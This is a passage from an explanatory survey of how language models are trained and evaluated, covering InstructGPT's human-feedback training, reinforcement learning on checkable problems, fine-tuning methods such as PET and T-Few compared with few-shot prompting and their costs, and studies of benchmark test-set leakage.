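### InstructGPT

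FLAN and T0 learned from academic datasets. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 on the kinds of requests that OpenAI's customers were actually making. Their method had three steps:

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts of this kind.
2. The contractors ranked several model answers to the same prompt. From rankings on 33,000 prompts, OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict which answer a person would prefer.
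3. GPT-3 answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from the version produced in step 1.

The contractors preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt written to make it follow instructions. In the best-known result, OpenAI had people compare each model's answers with those of one 175-billion-parameter reference model. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the reference model's more often than they did those of GPT-3, which is about 135 times its size.

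The final stage of the extra training took only 1.6% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, further training was more cost-effective than a larger model.

But they measured preference, and readers can easily prefer a small model that answers their question to a large one that rambles, even if the small model's answers are no more accurate. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size, although the larger InstructGPT models did better than their counterparts. The training also lowered scores on several academic tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing some ordinary pretraining into the last step reversed most of these losses.

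Ouyang and colleagues also trained two versions of the full-size GPT-3, one on about a million examples from the FLAN dataset and the other on about a million from T0. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of either model nearly 80% of the time. Classification and question answering, which dominate the academic collections, made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. How general a model becomes therefore depends on which tasks the developers include in its training.

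### Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers

Human rankings are slow and expensive to collect. For mathematics and programming, developers can replace them with an automatic check. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests. Correct attempts earn a reward of 1 and the others 0. Training then makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely, and the cycle repeats with new problems. Nobody has to write a solution for the model to copy. OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 brought the method to wide attention.

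Reinforcement learning depends heavily on the base model, because a model that never succeeds gets no rewards to learn from. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 1.6% chance of getting any reward in 16 attempts.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence under controlled conditions. They used chess, where software can check every move and the developers know exactly what the model has seen. They pretrained language models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on the move sequences of human games. They then trained the models on puzzles with written-out lines of play, and finally applied reinforcement learning to puzzles, rewarding only perfect solutions. The reinforcement-learning experiments used four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, each with several amounts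 of pretraining.

Their results fit the formula

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles the model solves at the first attempt. L is its pretraining loss, and f(L) is the score predicted from that loss at a fixed reference amount of reinforcement learning compute, C_ref. C_RL is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. The term g(N, T) is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in C_RL, and it depends on the number of parameters N and pretraining tokens T.

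Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, and the rank correlation rose from 0.93 at the lowest level of reinforcement learning compute to 0.99 at the highest. The rate of improvement depended mostly on how much text the model had seen (a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of that amount), and model size had a smaller effect.

The gap between stronger and weaker base models tended to widen, because the models with more pretraining also improved faster. That favours Pachocki's account, in which post-training mostly makes use of what pretraining creates. The exceptions were easy puzzles, where the stronger models had little left to gain. The experiments were also tiny, and the largest pretraining budget was about one five-thousandth of GPT-3's. But Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical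 text, using 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens.

They also studied how to split a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. When the budget is small, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, because reinforcement learning improves a weak model very little. The best share for reinforcement learning rises as the budget grows, and for the 20-million-parameter model it went from 5% to 32%.

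### Sutskever and the end of the age of scaling

Developers of the largest models seem to have moved their spending in the same direction. Ilya Sutskever, one of GPT-3's creators and formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, described the change in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and roughly 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could invest at low risk because they had a recipe that reliably turned more data and compute into better results. He expected the recipe to reach its limits because the supply of data is finite. He thought a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but doubted that it would transform everything.

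By then, companies had begun to scale reinforcement learning instead. Based on online posts, Sutskever thought they were spending more compute on it than on pretraining. He hesitated to call this scaling because it's unclear whether it is the most productive use of the compute. He thought the deeper problem was that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", and he suggested that the field needs new ideas as well as bigger computers.

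Sutskever later clarified that current methods would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025), after headlines had made his remarks sound like a prediction of a plateau. Pretraining has progressed more in the year since than his remarks about data might suggest, as the renewed fall in OpenAI's losses shows. He had allowed for this, mentioning signs that Google had found a way to get more out of pretraining for its Gemini models. A falling loss can't refute his separate claim about generalisation.

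### Drawing out ability or adding it

People who agree that large models need further training disagree about what that training does. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described InstructGPT's training as a process that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, arguing that it used so little extra compute and data that it had little opportunity to teach anything new. If Sutskever is right about how much compute this training now uses, that argument no longer applies to leading models. Settling the question would take direct evidence of what a model can do before and after the training.

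Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for it by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters:

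| | Chance per attempt, problem A | Chance per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning has made the model far more useful to someone who asks only once. But the base model could already solve both problems, and the trained model can no longer solve problem B.

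Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 billion to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The trained versions solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts, but the base models caught up at tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses could have produced this result, so the team read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On the grade-school test GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems, each in under 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one valid line of reasoning. The team concluded that current reinforcement learning helps a model find its good answers more efficiently but doesn't widen the range of problems it can solve.

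A model that is right once in 128 attempts is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is right. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's reasoning, not to measure its practical value. In ordinary use, raising the chance of success from 2% to 90% amounts to a new ability, so the dispute is partly about what "ability" means. The factual question is whether reinforcement learning ever produces solutions that the base model would not have found in any realistic number of attempts.

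In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the share of GSM8K problems solved at the first attempt from about 2% to about 18%, though some runs from such early checkpoints failed to improve. Success within 32 attempts also rose, so the model seems to have become able to solve more problems. When the team trained the model on written solutions before applying reinforcement learning, success within 32 attempts fell slightly during reinforcement learning. They attributed this to the written solutions, which had already shown the model good answers to the same questions and left it less to discover.

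That explanation can't account for Yue's mathematics results, because those models also went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Two other differences might explain them. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, and Yue's base models often needed more than that to catch up. Also, a small model early in pretraining has much left to learn, whereas a fully pretrained one may already be able to reach most of the solutions that reinforcement learning would find.

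Shen's chess models show both effects. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, and it also reinforced wrong moves. Some of these correct moves may be real discoveries, but a model that picks a move 4% of the time has a 93% chance of picking it at least once in 64 attempts, so by Yue's standard it could already find the move.

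The most useful attempt to reconcile the evidence, Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026), focuses on what the base model can do before reinforcement learning. It distinguishes how often a model produces a complete correct solution from how reliably it carries out each step when given the steps one by one. If both are high, reinforcement learning amplifies abilities the model already has. If the model can carry out the steps but almost never combines them, the combination is something new for it to learn. If it cannot carry out some of the steps, rewards will rarely help, and it needs more training data first.

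*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) supports the middle case. In its experiment, one model learned the component skills and another trained on the combined task, and then both received the same reinforcement learning. The first model could then solve problems that its earlier version could not, even with up to 512 attempts. The second model's earlier version could match its later performance with 32 attempts. But having the skills does not guarantee success. In Qu's tests on three small language models, some could perform every step reliably but still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. A modest amount of training on combined examples fixed this.

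This evidence suggests that post-training can draw out existing skills or add new ones, and that pretraining largely determines which. Later gains therefore cannot all be credited to pretraining, since new combinations of old skills are real additions. The content of pretraining also seems to matter, as well as its size. Bansal and colleagues compared two ways of strengthening their base model on harder mathematics. A 4-billion-parameter version started from a higher score but gained no more from reinforcement learning than the small model had. Adding 10 billion tokens of math-rich text to the small model's pretraining produced a much larger gain.

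### Does an instruction-tuned model still count as task-agnostic?

GPT-3's few-shot scores mattered because nobody had trained it on the tasks in the tests. FLAN and T0 kept to that standard by holding out whole types of task from training, so their results on those types are also task-agnostic. But it is hard to decide where one type ends and another begins. Sanh and colleagues call the sorting of tasks "fuzzy" and note that datasets labelled "commonsense" range from grade-school science to graduate-level theorems. They sorted tasks mostly by the format of the question, and sorting by the skill required would produce different groups.

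The same model can also count as fine-tuned on one test and task-agnostic on another. Sanh and colleagues trained T0++, an extended version of T0, on more datasets, including most of SuperGLUE. They report that it beats FLAN on COPA, a test of cause and effect, but COPA is part of SuperGLUE, so T0++ is a fine-tuned model on that test. It is task-agnostic on puzzles from the BIG-bench collection, which were not in its training data.

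Base models are also trained on some labelled data. Many websites consist of trivia questions with their answers, which is the kind of data someone would use to fine-tune a model for a trivia test. Sanh and colleagues suspect that such material explains much of what base models can do zero-shot. GPT-3 may therefore have had some training on tasks like TriviaQA, though its developers didn't intend it.

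Reinforcement learning makes the line harder to see, because developers choose its exercises one by one. Sutskever told Patel that companies have teams producing new training environments, and that people inadvertently take inspiration from the evaluations they want their model to do well on. He compared the result to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a less impressive career than a classmate who did well after 100 hours of practice. A model trained this way can have had a great deal of practice at a kind of test question without ever having seen the test. Sanh and colleagues published their list of datasets and prompts, so anyone can check which tests T0's training prepared it for, but outsiders can't check this for a commercial model whose developer keeps its training exercises private.

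## The view that training on the task keeps its advantage

Most supporters of fine-tuning accept that larger models do more from a prompt. They claim that if a developer has labelled examples of a task, updating a model's weights on them works better than putting them in a prompt, often even when the tuned model is far smaller.

### What weight updates can use

Fine-tuning can use as many labeled examples as a developer can collect, whereas a prompt holds only what fits in the model's window. For one of the SuperGLUE reading tasks, 32 examples would have taken up five times the space in GPT-3's window. Windows have since grown, and Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists models with room for 256,000 tokens, or about 1,700 examples of 150 tokens each. That is still small beside a typical fine-tuning set, and the model must process every example in the prompt each time it answers.

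Labels can also carry information that general text doesn't contain. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Mathur, Popuri and colleagues (2026) sorted Walmart survey comments into 16 topics. They tuned a model from the RoBERTa family, a small relative of BERT, on 21,000 labelled comments and compared it with a prompted GPT-3.5. In one type of error, GPT-3.5 filed comments like "Snack" under "No Complaint", but the company's scheme puts them under "Benefits". A larger model still couldn't infer this convention unless somebody wrote it into the prompt.

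Small models are also cheaper to run. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, Belcak and colleagues (2025) estimated that serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. They also estimated that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the large-model calls in three open-source agent frameworks, because most of those calls are narrow and repetitive.

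Then there is the problem of the moving target. A prompted model that overtakes last year's fine-tuned system has not necessarily overtaken fine-tuning, because somebody can tune the newer model too. On SuperGLUE, the tuned baseline had already risen 20 points, from BERT-Large to the much larger T5, by the time GPT-3 caught up with BERT-Large. (T5 also had a different design and training text, so size doesn't explain the whole rise.)

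### Pattern-exploiting training

Within months of GPT-3, Schick and Schütze (2020) published the first prominent reply, *It's Not Just Size That Matters*. They gave ALBERT, a model with 223 million parameters, 32 labelled examples per SuperGLUE task, the same number that GPT-3 had in its prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning does badly with so few examples because it replaces the model's last layer with a new one that outputs a label, and the new layer starts with no information about what the labels mean.

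Pattern-exploiting training (PET) keeps the original last layer and turns the task into filling in a blank. This suits ALBERT, which learned in pretraining to restore hidden words from the text on both sides. For film reviews, a person writes a pattern such as "[review] It was ___." and chooses a word for each label, such as "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative. The review from earlier becomes "The jokes fall flat and the plot drags. It was ___." Suppose ALBERT gives "great" a probability of 0.02 in the blank and "terrible" 0.06. PET ignores all other words, so the review is negative with probability 0.06 / (0.02 + 0.06), or 75%. Training on the labelled examples then adjusts the weights to raise the correct word's share. Because the model could already partly do the task, the labels only have to improve its predictions.

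Since nobody knows in advance which wording will work, PET combines several:

1. It tunes three copies of the model on each pattern.
2. All the copies together label a larger set of unlabelled examples, up to 20,000 per task. Patterns that did better before training get more weight.
3. A single ordinary classifier trains on those machine-made labels.

A variant called iPET repeats the labelling over several generations, with the models teaching one another on growing sets.

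On the SuperGLUE test set, ALBERT averaged 74.0 with PET and 75.4 with iPET, against 71.8 for GPT-3, which is 785 times its size. On three of the tasks, ALBERT averaged 66.6 with PET, 43.0 with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 32 examples, and 38.5 with the patterns but no labels. To separate the effect of the method from that of the model, Schick and Schütze also compared PET with prompting on a single model, XLNet. On CommitmentBank, which tests whether a text commits its writer to a claim, XLNet scored 88.7% when tuned with PET and 56.3% with the same examples in its prompt.

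PET's margin over GPT-3 is less secure than the averages suggest. When Schick and Schütze drew two other sets of 32 examples, PET averaged 63.2 on three tasks with one set and 67.6 with the other, compared with 65.4 for GPT-3. They had also picked ALBERT because it was the best model of its kind on SuperGLUE with full training data, an advantage that GPT-3's developers did not have. PET did much worse with GPT-2 in place of ALBERT. It was also no better than chance on WiC, the word-sense task that GPT-3 had failed too.

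PET also scored far below T5, which reached 89.3 after fine-tuning on the full training sets. That gap supports fine-tuning more than PET's narrow win over GPT-3 does. PET and GPT-3 scored close to each other with 32 labels, and T5 scored about 14 points higher with thousands more, though T5 was also about 50 times the size of ALBERT.

### T-Few and parameter-efficient fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning produces a new copy of the model for every task, which is impractical when the model takes up tens of gigabytes. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. The best-known method, LoRA, replaces each large weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices, and trains only B and A.

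*Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) introduced an even smaller addition, called (IA)³. Each layer of a model processes text by computing long lists of intermediate numbers, known as activations. (IA)³ multiplies some of these lists, element by element, by a learned list of the same length. If the activations are (2, −1, 4) and the learned list is (1.1, 0, 0.5), the result is (2.2, 0, 2), so training can strengthen, weaken or zero out each element. Every multiplier starts at 1, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. For an 11-billion-parameter model, the multipliers take up 4.2 megabytes, about a ten-thousandth of the model's size.

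The full recipe, T-Few, adds (IA)³ to T0, the instruction-tuned model described in the last section. It trains for 1,000 steps on the 20 to 70 labelled examples that GPT-3 would have had in its prompt. The training raises the probability of the right answer and lowers the probability of the wrong ones. Liu and colleagues used the same settings on every task because they had too few labels to spare any for tuning.

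They tested it on nine datasets held out from T0's training:

| Method | Parameters | Median accuracy (%) | Compute per query (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Few | 11 billion | 72.4 | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| T0, zero-shot | 11 billion | 66.9 | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| GPT-3, few-shot | 13 billion | 60.3 | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| GPT-3, few-shot | 175 billion | 66.6 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |

Instruction tuning was enough for the small T0 model to match the largest GPT-3 without seeing any examples of the task. Training on the task's own labels added the remaining 5.5 points.

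GPT-3 uses nearly 1,300 times as much compute as T-Few to answer a question, for three reasons. It has to process a median of 41 examples of 98 tokens each before a question of 103 tokens, which makes about 40 times as much text. It has 16 times as many parameters as T0, and T0 passes each token through only about half of its parameters, which adds another factor of two. A server can store its work on the examples and reuse it for the next question, which removes the factor of 40, but GPT-3 still needs about 30 times as much compute. Training T-Few used as much compute as GPT-3 needed for about 20 questions, and took half an hour on one GPU at a cost of about $2.

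T-Few also did well on RAFT, a set of 11 tasks modelled on real business uses, with 50 labelled examples each and hidden test answers. It scored 75.8%, ahead of GPT-3 at 62.7% and the human baseline at 73.5%. All these tests involve choosing among given answers, and Liu and colleagues left writing tasks such as summarisation for later. GPT-3 was also a base model from 2020, and the comparison looks different against prompted models from PaLM onwards.

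### How fine-tuning scales

The moving-target argument assumes that tuned models get better as they grow. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, tested this at Google with models of 1 billion to 16 billion parameters. They pretrained the models on English together with German or Chinese, and then tuned them for translation and summarisation on anywhere from 8,000 to 25 million examples. The loss after tuning fitted this formula:

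L(X, D_f) = A / (X^α × D_f^β) + E

D_f is the number of fine-tuning examples, and X is one other factor, such as the number of parameters. E is the loss that remains however large D_f and X become, and A, α and β are fitted numbers that vary by task.

This formula multiplies the terms for model size and labels, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues added a separate term for each factor in their pretraining formula. With a product, one factor can make up for the other. Suppose the exponent α for model size is 0.2 and the exponent β for labels is 0.1. Doubling the model multiplies the reducible part of the loss by 2^−0.2, or 0.87, and doubling the labels multiplies it by 0.93. A developer who can't afford the larger model could get the same improvement from four times as many labels, since 4^−0.1 is also 0.87. The product predicted held-out results somewhat better than a sum did when model size varied,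 and about equally well when the amount of pretraining text varied.

Increasing the model's size usually improved tuned performance more than increasing its pretraining text. The best tuning method depended on the number of labels. With a few thousand, it was best to train only a small addition to the model, either LoRA or a "soft prompt" (a set of learned numbers placed in front of the input). LoRA was the safer choice with somewhat more labels, and updating all the weights was worthwhile with millions. Making the additions larger hardly helped. The small additions gained more from a better base model than from more labels, so this kind of fine-tuning depends heavily on scale.

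This supports the moving-target argument but doesn't prove that the gap between tuned and prompted models will persist, because Zhang and colleagues did not measure how fast prompted models improve on the same tasks. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They used artificial languages, sets of symbol strings generated by fixed grammar rules, which no model could have seen in pretraining. They gave 18 open models of 0.5 billion to 13 billion parameters the same sample strings, either as training data or in the prompt, and tested whether each model could tell valid new strings from slightly corrupted ones. Larger models did better when prompted, but the tuned models all came close to the best possible performance regardless of size.

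The two results are compatible. Once tuned models have nearly mastered a task, they have little room to improve, so prompted models can catch up as they get larger. Translation leaves room for improvement at every size, so tuned models also keep improving as they grow. Scale alone is therefore most likely to match fine-tuning on tasks that are easy for a tuned model.

### What a million queries cost

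Suppose a company wants to classify a million texts over 30 days. Each text is 150 tokens long, and the answers are short enough to leave out of the cost. A few-shot prompt with 32 examples of 150 tokens adds 4,800 tokens to every query, or 4.8 billion in total. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gives a standard rate of $2.00 per million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol, so the examples cost $9,600 and the texts $300.

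Tuning a small open model costs almost nothing by comparison. The cloud company Together AI charges for the number of tokens in the training set times the number of passes through it (*Pricing*). With 10,000 labelled examples of 150 tokens each and three passes, that is 4.5 million tokens. Morph's *Together AI Pricing* (2026) lists a July 2026 rate of $0.48 per million tokens for LoRA on models of up to 16 billion parameters, so the run would cost about $2.

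But the $9,600 prompt cost can be cut if every query starts with the same examples, because the provider can store its processing of them and charge a lower rate for reusing it. For GPT-6.2 Sol, the cached rate is $0.10 per million tokens, a twentieth of the standard rate, which brings the cost of the examples down to $480. Refreshing the stored copy every 30 minutes, at $2.50 per million tokens, adds about $17 over the month. The discount doesn't apply if each query gets its own examples, as in most of OpenAI's tests of GPT-3.

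Together AI bills by the minute for a dedicated computer to run the tuned model, so the total depends on how long the computer stays on. Wyse's *Together AI* (2026) lists a price of $3.99 an hour for a single high-end GPU in April 2026. At an assumed ten queries a second, a million queries take about 28 hours.

| Setup | Examples or training | Texts or GPU rental | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol, examples at full price | $9,600 | $300 | $9,900 |
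| GPT-6.2 Sol, examples cached | $497 | $300 | $797 |
| Tuned small model, GPU on for 30 days | $2 | $2,873 | $2,875 |
| Tuned small model, GPU on for 28 hours | $2 | $111 | $113 |

Caching cuts the cost of the prompt by more than 90%, which makes prompting cheaper than running a tuned model on a GPU that sits idle most of the month. Tuning is still cheaper for a company that can process its texts in one batch or share the GPU among many tasks. Cheaper general models narrow the gap further. GPT-6 Luna would do the whole job with cached examples for about $32 on a discounted tier that OpenAI is winding down. In 2022, cost alone settled the choice in favor of fine-tuning. It no longer does, so a company also has to know whether the cheap prompted model is accurate enough.

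### Labels, shortcuts and new tasks

The table leaves out human labelling, the most expensive item. Mathur and colleagues estimated that the labels behind their tuned model cost about $11,000, or 37 to 52 cents each, depending on whether the 9,000 comments they set aside for validation are counted. At that rate, the 10,000 labels in the example would cost $3,700 to $5,200, far more than the training or the GPU. Prompting GPT-3.5 on 10,000 comments cost between $3.40 and $44, depending on how they batched the comments and how many examples they included. Many companies have collected labels for years and can ignore the labelling cost, but a company starting a new task would have to pay it.

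Mathur and colleagues' tuned model got an F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed and false labels) of 96%, against 83% for the best GPT-3.5 prompt. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the gap is weak evidence about current models. Their best system, which scored 97.5%, used the tuned model for most comments and GPT-3.5 only for those where the tuned model's confidence was low.

A second reply is that a tuned model may learn the wrong thing. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that happens to go with the right answer in its training data instead of doing the task. Suppose that 90% of the negative reviews in a training set contain the word "not", and only 10% of the positive ones do. A model that looks only for "not" will score 90% on test reviews from the same source. On reviews from another website, where "not" is equally common in both kinds, it will score 50%. This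 drop can't be seen on a test set drawn from the same narrow data as the training set, so the published scores of tuned systems may overstate how well they would work elsewhere.

Prompted models can also rely on shortcuts. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that general language models rely on accidental links between a sentence's form and its topic. Tang and colleagues (2023), as summarised in *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents* (2025), found that models also pick up shortcuts from the examples in a prompt. In the artificial-language experiments of Ghosh and colleagues, tuned models did better on new strings from the language they had learned, but tuned and prompted models did equally well on different languages. This suggests that a tuned model can lose its advantage outside its training data, but not that it falls behind.

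Finally, each new task needs its own training run. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, a study of extracting relations such as "born in" from text, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) note that a classifier tuned to a fixed list of relations needs retraining whenever somebody adds one. A prompted model needs only a new line in its instructions. Small additions have made retraining much less of a burden. The (IA)³ multipliers for 10,000 tasks would take about as much disk space as one copy of T0, and a single server can handle queries for different tasks together by applying different multipliers to each. *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a computing guide from Stanford's RCpedia, explains that LoRA files are also portable, so a team can train one in the cloud and run it on its own machines.

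Access to the strongest models is a harder problem. In May 2026, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will not be able to start new runs either. A tuned model also stops working when OpenAI retires its base model, and the only two models on the company's fine-tuning price list, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, are due to shut down on 14 January 2027. The moving-target argument depends on being able to tune each new model as it appears, which OpenAI's customers can no longer do.

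## The view that benchmark curves overstate what scale does

The three views so far all rest on benchmark scores. People who hold the fourth view accept that larger models score higher, but doubt that the whole rise reflects greater ability. They attribute part of it to test questions in the training text, prompts that testers chose using many labelled examples, and scoring rules that make a gradual gain look sudden.

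### Test questions in GPT-3's training text

Training data drawn from a large share of the web probably includes some of the benchmark tests, because people post them online. If larger models memorise more of their training data, these leaks inflate the larger models' scores more, so scores rise faster with size than ability does.

Brown and colleagues meant to remove every overlap between GPT-3's training text and the benchmarks, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. They instead estimated how much the remaining overlap affected the scores. For each benchmark, they flagged any test item that shared a run of roughly 13 words with the training text, then compared GPT-3's score on the unflagged items with its score on the full test. A lower score on the unflagged items would suggest that memorised answers had inflated the full-test score.

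This rule flagged more than half of the items in a quarter of the benchmarks. Most scores hardly changed when the flagged items were removed, and scores did not fall more on benchmarks with more flagged items. Many of the flags were false alarms. On three reading tests, the rule flagged over 90% of the items, but in every case the team checked, the training text contained only the passage, not the questions and answers. LAMBADA had a substantial real leak, but GPT-3's score on its clean items was within 0.5% of its full score.

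The GPT-3 team marked two suspicious results with an asterisk. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the clean items. A model 25 times smaller dropped by a similar amount despite having much less capacity to memorise, so the team suspected that the flagged items were easier. On the Winograd pronoun puzzles, scores fell by 2.6%, and the team found 132 of the puzzles in the training text in a different format. They also withheld results on five language-modelling datasets that were almost entirely in the training text.

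The comparison between GPT-3 and smaller models matters most for the question of scale. If GPT-3 owed its lead to memorized answers, its scores should have dropped more on clean items than the smaller models' scores did, and the team saw no noticeable difference. However, the clean items may be easier or harder than the rest. Singh (2026) points out in *LeakScale* that exact matching also misses paraphrases and translations.

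### A fresh copy of an arithmetic test

Outsiders usually can't search a commercial model's training text, but they can write a new test that closely resembles the old one and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Human writers produced 1,205 new word problems, called GSM1k, without help from a language model. The team matched the two sets on the number of solution steps and the size of the answers.

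They also checked that the new problems resembled the old ones and were no harder. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Volunteers given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones.

Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral did worse at almost every size, while the leading 2024 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lost almost no accuracy. Even the models with inflated scores had some real skill. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved over half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama model with more than 25 times its parameters.

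Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no drop. Zhang and colleagues doubted that Mistral had filtered the training text of that model alone. They thought it more likely that a strong enough model learns grade-school arithmetic whether or not it has seen the test. If so, a leak inflates scores most on questions that a model could not otherwise answer, and it is hard to detect leaks in the strongest models with an easy test.

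Memorised text also explained only part of the drops. Models that gave the GSM8K questions a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was loose. The paper reports it as 0.36, which it calls a rank correlation in one place and the square of one in another. One of the models with the largest drops did not give the questions an especially high probability. Its developers had trained it with a reward model, which may have passed on GSM8K's lines of reasoning. Developers can also inflate a score by collecting training data that resembles a test, or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it. The Llemma models, however, had a few GSM8K problems in their training text and showed almost no drop.

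### How much a leak is worth

Researchers can measure the effect of a leak directly by adding test questions to the training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, pretrained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. They added between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, a set of 5,000 competition problems that require a written solution, to the training data.

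With ten or fewer copies of the test in their training text, the models did about as badly as models that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies are 140 million tokens, or about 2% of its training text, far more than a few stray copies on the web would supply. The models had learned no mathematics from the copies, since scores fell back to nearly zero when the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

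Larger models' test loss fell more for any given number of copies of the test data, even though those copies made up a smaller share of their training text. This is the clearest support for the claim that leaks make scaling curves steeper.

The same experiments also suggest that the effect of contamination fades with more training. When Schaeffer and colleagues kept training on new, clean text, the contaminated models' loss on the test rose, because the leaked copies became a smaller share of the training data. Larger models lost the advantage sooner. Among the 34-million-parameter models, those with about 32 copies or more got worse with extra clean text, and at 93 million parameters a single copy was enough. Developers now train well past the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, so a few leaked copies should matter less than they would have under that rule. It is uncertain how far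 these results apply to much larger models, since even the largest model tested has about one five-hundredth of GPT-3's parameters.

Singh studied leaks by further training existing models on secret information about a test. Each task had four choices, and the right one depended on a private rule that nobody could work out from the question. For each model and type of task, Singh trained one LoRA adapter on the rules for half of the tasks and another on the rules for the rest, so every task had an exposed and an unexposed version of the same model. The unexposed versions scored about 25%, the same as guessing. Exposure added between 3.2 and 10.7 points.

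The larger model did not always gain more. On database queries, Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 gained 10.7 points and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gained 3.2. On Python tasks, Gemma gained 4.3 points and Mistral gained 7.2. The two models differ in many ways besides size, so this comparison cannot show whether size matters.

Singh's models also kept most of their gains when the questions were reworded, whereas Schaeffer's lost all of theirs, probably because different kinds of material leaked. A model that has memorised a short fact, such as which option goes with which key, can still use it when the question changes, but memorised working for one set of numbers doesn't help with another. A steady score on reworded questions is therefore weak evidence that a model never saw the test.

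### Leaks in the base models of 2026

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) offers direct evidence of test-set leakage in current models. The researchers gave four public base models a few solved examples and one test question, and let them keep writing after the answer. Some wrote out the next questions in the test set, in order and with the correct answers. One reproduced a coding problem, including a typo in the original. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question and its reference answer.

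They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, giving no credit for leaked items.

| Base model | HumanEval items leaked (%) | GSM8K items leaked (%) | Average score | Average without leaked items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 0.8 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Tencent's Hy3-preview | 6.7 | 5.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8 | 4.4 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3 | 80.1 | 85.2 | 68.6 |

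On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Baidu's model falls from first place to last when scores are corrected for leaked problems. The correction denies credit for leaked problems that a model could have solved unaided, and it can miss answers that a model stored but did not recite. The difference between the models is still large enough to matter. Two of them lost less than 1.5 points, so a high score does not require a leak.

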